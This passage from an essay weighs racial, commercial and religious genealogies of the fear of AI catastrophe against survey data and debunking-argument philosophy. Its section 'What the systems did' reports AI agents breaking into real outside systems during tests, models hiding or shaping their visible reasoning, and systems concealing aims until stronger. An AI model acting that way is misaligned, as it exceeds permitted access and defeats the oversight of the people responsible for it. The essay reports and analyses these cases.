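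James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, doubts that any of this was disinterested reasoning. He traces it to the RAND Corporation, a think tank where Cold War strategists treated intelligence as pure calculation, and says that early AI pioneers, including Turing, inherited this framework. The dates don't fit Turing, who published his test in 1950 and had been writing about intelligent machines in Britain since the 1940s. O'Sullivan also credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea that machines would improve their own design. But the source for this is von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled him talking only about accelerating technology. The idea of self-improving machines appears in Good's paper.

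Later scholarship has been less orderly than Good's. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 items on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81 left, each of which at least two of them read. They found a fragmented literature with many bold claims and little support. Many papers defined AI by contrast with a human rival, often referring to the Turing test. A considerable proportion defined the dangerous machine by consciousness, sentience or some other inner state, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

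Neither Good's argument nor the four-step argument depends on any of this. But some academics who write about the danger are evidently imagining a person, so reasoning about computers can't fully explain even their fear.

The review is limited as evidence about the fear in general because it covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also say that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is odd because both men attack warnings about it.

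### Who gains from alarm

O'Sullivan's main explanation is commercial. Companies that warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them justify huge investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to very few people. The promise of superintelligence also excuses losses, since normal accounting hardly seems to apply to something promoted as humanity's last invention. O'Sullivan adds that the public meanwhile forgets Amazon warehouse workers, whose movements are dictated by an algorithm.

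Commercial self-interest is a better explanation than white crisis for why a chief executive would warn about a product while hurrying to build it. It doesn't explain where the warning came from, because Turing, Wiener and Good gave it earlier and had no AI products to sell. It also doesn't fit people who want AI research banned, since a ban would put the companies out of business.

O'Sullivan complains that a US executive order on AI imposed its strongest obligations on large models with hypothetical dangers and did less about present harms. That supports his point about distraction. But if companies issued the warnings to secure light regulation, they failed, since the order required them to share technical information with the government. This isn't decisive, because a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

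O'Sullivan emphasizes the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board backed down. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence serves power, and that companies drop it when it conflicts with profit. That may describe the episode fairly, but it is too flexible as a general theory, because a company that acts on its warnings and a company that ignores them would both confirm it.

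Most Americans suspect a motive of this kind. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, 78% agreed that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power (CBS News, 2026). Agreement was 80% among white respondents, 73% among Hispanic respondents and 71% among Black respondents.

The commercial explanation can account for some racial harm without a racial motive. O'Sullivan mentions Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis, where Musk's AI company releases 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants into the air. A company looking for cheap land and weak opposition could have chosen the site without thinking about race, though racial history would help explain who lived there.

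### What the systems did

Perhaps people fear AI because of what it does. Bareis and colleagues argue that people can only judge how plausible it is that AI will escape control, not prove or disprove it. This is reasonable for extinction itself, but people can observe some of the steps that would lead to it.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the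 UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

These findings bear on the second and third steps of the argument for catastrophe, unintended aims and resistance to correction, though what they describe is far less severe than human extinction. Still, a security engineer in Nairobi or Seoul who read the reports would have a reason to worry that is unrelated to white crisis. The companies might have published them partly to advertise how powerful their systems are, but admitting to a break-in also harms the companies.

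Incidents in 2026 can't explain fears from 1951 or 1965. Public concern also hasn't consistently risen as AI has become more capable. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. By March 2025 AI systems were far more capable, but only 37% of a much smaller sample were concerned. YouGov reported that the share rose again later that year.

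Publicity probably explains the high figure in 2023. The poll took place within weeks of a widely reported open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the question about extinction came after two others. Working in technology makes little difference. When YouGov asked whether any technology might end the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned, compared with 41% of all Americans. Many people who have worked in technology know nothing about training AI, so this is only a weak test of whether expertise matters.

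### Fear by race in the United States

If white crisis produced the fear of AI, we would expect white people to feel that fear most. YouGov reported results by race for two of its 2025 polls. In March it repeated its 2023 question about the end of the human race, and in August it asked about causes of extinction.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned, March | 12% | 23% | 15% |
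| Somewhat concerned, March | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| Not sure, March | 13% | 13% | 24% |
| Respondents, March | 710 | 155 | 157 |
| Chose AI as a likely cause, August | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| Respondents, August | 721 | 145 | 178 |

Black Americans were nearly twice as likely as white Americans to be very concerned. The difference is 11 percentage points, barely more than its margin of error of roughly 10 points, which is large because the poll had so few Black respondents. When the two levels of concern are combined, the totals are 40% and 37%, which is no real difference. The much larger 2023 poll also seems to have found somewhat more concern among Black respondents. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI belongs especially to white people, though they don't show that Black Americans are more afraid of it.

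Concern about extinction also differed little by party. In the March poll, 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were concerned, and Pew found the parties similarly close on AI in daily life.

Attitudes to AI in general fit the racial explanation better. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In the survey, 43% of white adults said AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 24% of Asian adults. Black respondents were more often unsure, and among those with an opinion, the gap between white and Black adults falls from eight points to about six.

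The biggest difference is between Asian Americans and everyone else, and it remains when Gottfried and colleagues account for gender, age, income and education. Asian adults are also much more likely to use chatbots (70%, compared with 49% or less in the other groups). People may come to like chatbots by using them, or may use them more because they already like them. Either would explain some of the difference without a racial crisis. Most people in every group also think AI is advancing too quickly.

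The groups divide differently on regulation. YouGov (2026) found in spring 2026 that 56% of Hispanic and 51% of white citizens wanted AI to be much more regulated, but only 30% of Black citizens did. Unease about white decline can't easily explain why Hispanic Americans were at least as keen on regulation as white Americans.

Ali's claim about urgency also fits the public poorly, because most people are calm about extinction. People who feel they are in a crisis usually vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026 in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

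### Who works on the danger

Ali could fairly answer that his claim is about the people who developed the story, not the millions who later heard it. Surveys give some support to his premise that these people are mostly white and male. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists, many of whom work on or give money to AI safety, 76% of respondents were white and 71% were male. White people were overrepresented compared with the US population, which is about 58% non-Hispanic white, but not compared with the British population, and many respondents lived in Europe. The survey also missed most AI researchers, who have no connection with effective altruism.

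People outside the West also expect machines to overtake humans. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74 years. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The legal scholar Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi to train African researchers to work on AI's gravest risks, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales studies global catastrophes for Spanish-speaking countries.

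In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The party has no stake in white dominance. It does want more influence over international rules for AI, and a danger to all humanity is a good argument for having such rules, so O'Sullivan's suspicion about motives applies in Beijing as well as in California.

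Concern about AI differs more between countries than between American racial groups. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States, where it is 50%. The countries close to the American level included Brazil, where most people are not white, as well as Italy, Australia and Greece, which weakens the case that the anxiety is Western. The figure was only 16% in South Korea, where nearly a third of the population is Christian, which gives little support to the religious explanation either. People could also answer Pew's question with their jobs in mind.

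### Spread and independent invention

Most of these findings are consistent with Ali's theory, because an idea can spread far beyond the people who first had a use for it. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, and Chinese researchers could have picked it up from the English-language papers they read. Groups like those in Kenya and Latin America often have ties to effective altruism, so their agreement with Western researchers is not independent evidence about where the fear came from.

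But if a Chinese official, a Kenyan lawyer and a Black voter in Atlanta can all fear AI without any anxiety about white decline, as this defence allows, something else must sustain their fear. It might be Good's argument, the reported incidents, publicity or self-interest, any of which could also sustain the fear of a white engineer in California. To show that white crisis still matters in the engineer's case, Ali would have to find something in that fear that these other causes don't explain. A survey could check whether white researchers give higher odds of extinction than Chinese colleagues who expect equally powerful machines equally soon, or whether they talk much more about losing status and being replaced.

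A colonial explanation would have more difficulty accounting for a fear that arose independently of Europe. It is probably too late to find someone who reached Good's conclusion without any contact with Western computing, but the fear of rebellious tools is older. In the *Popol Vuh*, a sacred narrative of the K'iche' Maya, grinding stones and cooking pots turn on the wooden people who have used them and crush their faces. Their grievance makes them closer to the Robots of *R.U.R.* than to Good's machine. The surviving text dates from after the Spanish conquest, but Moche artists in northern Peru painted weapons and other objects fighting human beings many centuries before Pizarro arrived, so they could not have learned the story from Europeans.

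## Objections to genealogical readings and the replies

Even if a historian showed that white crisis helped to produce the fear of AI, many philosophers would answer that this would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous. They would be mostly right, though a belief's origin can sometimes weaken our reasons for holding it, and genealogies have uses besides discrediting beliefs.

### The genetic fallacy

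The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false merely from its origin. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, distinguished how someone arrives at a theory from whether the evidence supports it. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) suggests that this mattered to him because the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933. A standard defence against judging ideas by their origins therefore seems to have begun as a defence against racists. Ali is obviously not doing what the Nazis did, but someone who rejected the AI warning just because white men developed it would be making the same kind of mistake.

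Few critics openly argue that a belief is false because of its origin. Ali never infers that AI is safe, and he ends by calling for resistance to it. His defenders can also say that a belief's origin may make us less entitled to hold it without showing that it is false. Srinivasan cites the Greek thinker Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. The gods might still look like people, but a Greek who believed this only because he was human would need a better reason.

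### When an origin discredits a belief

Philosophers use debunking arguments in debates about subjects as varied as colour, free will and mathematics (Korman, *Debunking arguments*). Kahane (2011) sets out the basic structure of these arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*.

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth about the subject.
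3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

An unjustified belief may still be true. Someone who predicts rain from a coin toss has no justification for the prediction, but it may be correct.

Nearly every belief has an off-track cause somewhere in its history. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. An off-track cause discredits a belief only if it leaves no room for evidence to have produced it, and only if that cause is what sustains the belief now. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. If the disease only drew his attention to something real, or made him look for good reasons which he then found, it does not discredit his ideas.

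A debunking argument against the AI warning therefore has to meet three conditions:

- The proposed origin explains why people believe the warning.
- The origin is insensitive to the truth, so people would believe the warning whether or not AI was dangerous.
- The belief has no independent support.

White crisis would easily meet the condition about truth, since how threatened white people feel has nothing to do with how a neural network behaves. The condition about independent support is much harder to meet, because someone who first feared AI because of a racist uncle could since have read the 2026 reports of AI systems breaking into outside computers and now fear AI for that reason.

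Kahane thinks debunking arguments work best against beliefs that people hold on intuition, without further reasons. Most of the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on intuition in this way, because researchers can test whether AI systems pursue unintended aims or resist correction. The percentages people attach to extinction are more vulnerable to debunking. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points", which Robbins (2026) quotes approvingly in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. If these estimates do express moods, the causes of those moods matter and could include race or religion, whether the estimate is 25% or a sceptic's 1%.

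Srinivasan doubts that even this careful form of debunking can succeed. She imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination. She would reply that she reached her view by reflecting on women's experiences. Whether she or the critic is right about how she formed her view depends partly on whether feminism is true, so the critic has to assume what he set out to prove. Similarly, if a critic says that people fear AI because they absorbed an apocalyptic subculture, they can reply that they followed an argument about machines. The critic then has to examine whether that argument is good or only persuasive, which the genealogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

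### Discounting the witnesses

A genealogy can do the most damage when people can't check the argument for themselves and have to rely on experts, as most people do.

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. People the reader trusts are warning of the danger, and the reader thinks such people are four times as likely to warn if it is real as if it isn't. AI systems have also behaved in worrying ways, which the reader thinks is three times as likely if the danger is real. As in the earlier example about Stoddard, the reader multiplies the odds by each ratio.

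| Evidence the reader accepts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Testimony only | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Behaviour only | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Both | 12 to 19 | 39% |

Now a critic convinces the reader that these experts would have issued the same warnings if AI were harmless, because the warnings express an inherited fear. The testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it no longer counts as evidence, and the reader's probability falls sharply, from 39% to 14%. It doesn't fall back to 5%, because the critic has said nothing about what the systems did. To lower it below 14% using the testimony alone, the critic would have to show that the experts are *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, and it is hard to see why they would be.

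A weaker finding would have less effect. If inherited fear made the experts only somewhat too ready to warn, the ratio might be 2 instead of 4, and the reader would end at 24%.

The critic could attack the starting point instead. Perhaps the 5% came from films and sermons, and a reader without that background would have started at 1%. That reader would reach 11% with both pieces of evidence and only 3% with behaviour alone. This objection is at least as damaging as discrediting the witnesses. But the 1% also came from somewhere, and the critic needs to explain why that source is better.

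The 39% figure is also correct only if the experts' testimony adds evidence beyond the behaviour itself. If the experts are warning only because of incidents the reader already knows about, multiplying by both ratios counts those incidents twice. The correct figure would then have been 14% from the start, and a genealogy of the experts' fears would not change it.

A reader can accept some of a witness's claims and reject others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who considers talk of extinction by 2030 a fantasy, does this with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objects to the attempts to "assassinate Coxon's character" and accepts him as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but treats some of his other claims as speculation or as outside his expertise. A critic who suspects racial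 influence could be just as selective, because an engineer who has absorbed a racist picture of intelligence may still report accurately what a model did.

### The company people keep

Many critics of AI risk discourse point out who its participants associate with. Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the rationalist community incubated race science, among other things, and that this matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. The usual objection is that this is guilt by association. Brennan makes a version of this objection, complaining that Torres treats people who share one belief as if they shared all their beliefs.

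The objection is sound against anyone who rejects an argument because of who else accepts it. But Duncan is asking about trust, and a person's associates can be relevant to that. If a hospital had concealed its death rates, patients would sensibly want a second opinion on a diagnosis from one of its surgeons, even though the diagnosis might be correct. Similarly, a community that accepted poor evidence about race and IQ might be careless with evidence on other subjects. This is a reason to give its members' testimony less weight, though only a little less for a member who argued against the race science. It is not a reason to doubt reports from outside the community.

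Critics can also use guilt by association against people who deny the danger. Heffernan (2026), in *From celebrity intellectual to anti-woke outlaw*, attacks Pinker, a prominent sceptic about extinction from AI, partly over his associations and admirers. If having bad associates refuted a person's opinions, we would have to reject both the warning and its denial, even though one of them must be true.

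### Choosing the ancestors

Ideas, like people, have many ancestors, so a determined genealogist can usually find a reputable or a disreputable one. Ali traces the fear of AI to Joachim of Fiore and the Crusades. Moynihan finds another medieval source, or at least a close resemblance, in theologians of the Ashʿarite school of Islam and later Christians such as William of Ockham. They objected to the idea that God had to act as human reason expected, and ended up imagining a being of unlimited power whom no rule could bind. Moynihan compares this being to an unaligned superintelligence.

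Ali thinks that hostility to Islam passed into AI along with the Western apocalyptic tradition. The same method could trace the fear of superintelligence to Muslim theology, which poses a difficulty for Ali's account. Little documentary evidence connects either lineage to modern ideas about AI, and a reader who saw only one of them would be badly misled.

Ali could fairly reply that every history is selective, and that leaving things out doesn't by itself make one defective. Geraci's earlier choice of ancestors for the modern belief left out race, so Ali was restoring something missing. This reply works as long as Ali presents his account as a supplement. If he claims that a particular ancestor *explains* the belief, he has to show that it mattered more than those he left out, using historians' tests of influence.

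A critic can check for unfair selection by applying the same method to a cause they support. Stoddard's ally Madison Grant was also a leading American conservationist who helped found the Save the Redwoods League and campaigned to save the bison. Wildlife conservation has a far better documented connection with Stoddard's circle than AI safety does, yet hardly anyone concludes from this that redwoods don't need protecting. Historians have instead used the connection to ask whom the early conservationists wanted to keep out of the forests, including the Indigenous people who lived in some of them. The history of AI risk discourse could be useful in the same way.

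### Theories that absorb every result

Ali's idea of algorithmic racism seems to fit anything that could happen, and a theory that rules nothing out explains nothing.

The best reply is that a broad theory doesn't have to be testable itself if it leads to narrower claims that are. Srinivasan holds a view much like Ali's, that patriarchy, capitalism and racism can "reconstitute themselves" when people change how they describe the world, and historians can show this happening in some cases. After the American Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test that didn't mention race. The president of the state's constitutional convention said openly that the delegates had come to exclude Black voters, and Black registration then collapsed. We know who replaced the old rule, why they did it and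 that the result stayed much the same.

To support the claim about AI, Ali would need evidence of that kind, such as a case in which a funder switched from talking about national or racial destiny to talking about humanity's future in space, but kept supporting the same people for the same reasons. If a thorough search of archives found many funders whose choices changed along with their vocabulary, the claim would be weaker.

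The warning about AI can also become unfalsifiable, as Barnett and colleagues complained about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its proponents can treat bad behavior as confirmation of the danger and explain good behavior as a system hiding its aims until it is stronger. The remedy is again a narrower claim that researchers can test. If some systems hide their aims, they should behave worse when they have good evidence that nobody is watching, and researchers can create those conditions. People on either side who won't say what would change their minds are poorly placed to criticize the other side's claims as unfalsifiable.

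### Histories on every side

AI optimism and AI criticism have histories as well. Moynihan thinks that both those who fear superintelligence and the accelerationists who welcome it have inherited religious patterns. The accelerationists' forerunners include the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become divine by rejecting all moral restraint, and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected a planetary mind to displace humanity. If Ali is right to find Joachim's threefold pattern in Marx, then Joachim is one of the critics' forerunners.

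Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Srinivasan goes further and thinks general debunking arguments may defeat themselves. A critic who says we can't trust beliefs we owe to an accident of history relies on a principle about knowledge, and people owe such principles to accidents of history too. Her example is a principle popular with philosophers who trained recently at Oxford.

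A defender of Ali could answer that the two sides are not in the same position. Srinivasan calls it "genealogical luck" when a person's history has led them to the truth. People born after Darwin have this luck, because they can know that living things only look designed. She accepts that claims to such luck have often been used to excuse domination, as when Western governments spread their values "by tank or drone". But she thinks it is different when Black women say that subjugation has taught them something about race and gender that others miss.

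Someone's social position can plausibly give them evidence, as it did for the Black patients whom the hospitals' program passed over. But neither being oppressed nor being a well-paid engineer in San Francisco teaches anyone whether a system trained in a particular way will resist being switched off. Ali's critics should listen carefully to what colonised peoples know about colonialism, and everyone should judge claims about software mainly on evidence of how it behaves.

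Arguments about money can also be turned on either side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes critics who "follow the money" and conclude that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston applies the same method to the critics and finds industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" for promoting them. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. Both accounts of the funding may be true, in which case neither settles which side is right.

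### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only "because we're male" and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. That reasoning concerns sex rather than race, but it has the same form. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* describes the evolutionary version, in which a critic tells people that they *just* believe something because they evolved to, and therefore aren't justified. The argument depends mostly on the word "just", which rules out any good reasons they may also have.

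In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, apologised for any offence and said the accusation puzzled him. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", but distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. If he has described his record accurately, he did not do what Alexander accused him of, because one can call an idea preposterous without commenting on why people hold it.

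The first of Pinker's four arguments is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop just short of human ability. He adds that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training.

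This part of the exchange shows how an idea can gain support that doesn't depend on its origin. Alexander cites psychologists' research on general intelligence in people, but he also appeals to measurements of rats, primates and AI models, and someone could accept the evidence about AI models while rejecting everything the eugenicists wrote. That evidence is weakened by the fact that newer models have had more money, data and computing power than older ones, so all their abilities could improve together without being closely related. Testing this would require comparing models of about the same size and cost, which can be done without knowing about Galton.

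Alexander said that after answering the arguments he would move on to "directly impugning your honor", and that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. He may have been partly joking, but someone who objects to personal attacks probably shouldn't plan one. Pinker's much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the year considered most likely when the forecast was published, was then about six weeks away. This is fair criticism, because a forecaster's record, unlike the forecaster's sex, bears on how far to trust the next prediction.

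In a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins observes that the two men both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. They disagree about what kind of thing the machine is, and no discovery about either man's motives could settle that.

Alexander deals with motives much better in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which argues against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to help their own business. Instead of speculating about motives in return, he asks what else would be true if the theory were correct:

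- **Independent experts should be calmer.** A 2024 survey covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.
- **The warnings should have started with the companies.** Anthropic's Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

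The evidence about dates is very good, but the evidence about experts is weaker than Alexander thinks, because he gives no matching figure for company employees. He also counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as having no tie to a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. The evidence counts mainly against the idea that companies invented the fear, and they could still be spreading a fear that began elsewhere.

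Ball claims in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story of extinction, and that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" rather than probabilities. But he also mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. He has a better point when he complains that journalists rarely ask why building AI should make someone an authority on human extinction. A reader can ask that question about testimony without deciding that the framing matters more than whether the danger is real.

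### What else a genealogy can do

Several philosophers think genealogies are most useful when they aren't meant to discredit beliefs. The French philosopher Michel Foucault cared less about whether ideas were true than about what people did with them. His history of the prison describes how prisons helped create a new type of person, the "delinquent", for experts to study and police to watch. Colin Koopman, an American philosopher influenced by Foucault, thinks it isn't very interesting to learn merely that a practice could have been different. He thinks it matters more to learn how people put the practice together, because this exposes assumptions on which it still depends.

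In a recent example that Srinivasan discusses, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights became prominent in the 1970s partly because it justified Western intervention in former colonies, while its focus on a basic minimum left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that we shouldn't blame human rights for what people do in their name. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why a way of talking succeeded by what it allows powerful people to do, not blaming the rights themselves, and that he could be right even if human rights are genuine. She admits that such explanations need some process that selects the useful way of talking, and that this process is hard to identify.

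A genealogy can also support an idea. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small community in which someone up a tree can see a predator that those on the ground can't. Everyone benefits if people observe carefully and report honestly. This partly fictional story gives us a reason to value truthfulness by showing what it is for. Williams called such accounts "vindicatory". Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher who has written a history of this method, calls them "pragmatic genealogies" because they trace ideas to practical needs. He points out that they can also lead us to revise an idea if it turns out to serve a need we don't have or don't endorse.

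One could tell a story of this kind about existential risk. People mostly learn to handle dangers by trial and error, as when they build safer bridges after some have fallen down. A community whose tools could destroy it could not learn about that danger this way, so it would have good reason to invent a concept for disasters that leave no survivors, whatever its members thought about race. But this reason supports only the part of Bostrom's original concept that concerns extinction, not the part about failing to become posthuman.

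Srinivasan is interested in "worldmaking", by which she means changing the world by changing how people represent it. Campaigners who replaced "prostitute" with "sex worker", for example, made it natural to ask about labour rights. She thinks a genealogy can help with this if it identifies the individuals, groups and institutions that established an idea and keep it in place, because people may be able to remake what people have made. But she warns that new words alone may change very little.

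### What Ali's argument can do

Ali's argument can't debunk the AI warning, partly because his historical claim is cautious. To debunk a belief by its origin, an argument must rule out the possibility that evidence produced the belief. Ali says only that white crisis contributed to a project with many other causes, and one of those causes could be that some people noticed a real danger.

Ali does much better at exposing assumptions. Even Geraci accepted his criticism about race. Ali also gives readers a reason to ask whom a writer means by "humanity". These points would hold even if Joachim of Fiore had influenced nobody and historians rejected the whole lineage.

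Ali's claim that talk of existential risk helps maintain white dominance resembles Moyn's claim about human rights. It could be true, and it would be important if it were. But Moyn can point to interventions that governments justified by appealing to human rights, whereas Ali's main example is a photograph in a magazine. The history of the Crusades adds little support. Srinivasan recalls Nietzsche's warning that what an institution or idea once did may not be what it does now, so how a medieval pope used the idea of apocalypse can't tell us how a technology company uses it.

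Ali widens readers' options somewhat. Those who have always assumed that superintelligence is humanity's next step may find it liberating to learn that this idea has a history and that other peoples have imagined the future differently. But he then offers readers mainly a choice between submitting to AI and waging a holy war against it, which leaves out regulation, a temporary pause and useful software with narrow purposes. He also doesn't try to vindicate any part of the idea of existential risk, although extinction would kill the people he cares about too.

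He is weakest at the practical task that Srinivasan describes. He makes whiteness the agent, which leaves his readers nobody to persuade, vote out or replace. Someone who wanted to use his genealogy to change how people talk about AI would first have to identify the people he doesn't name.
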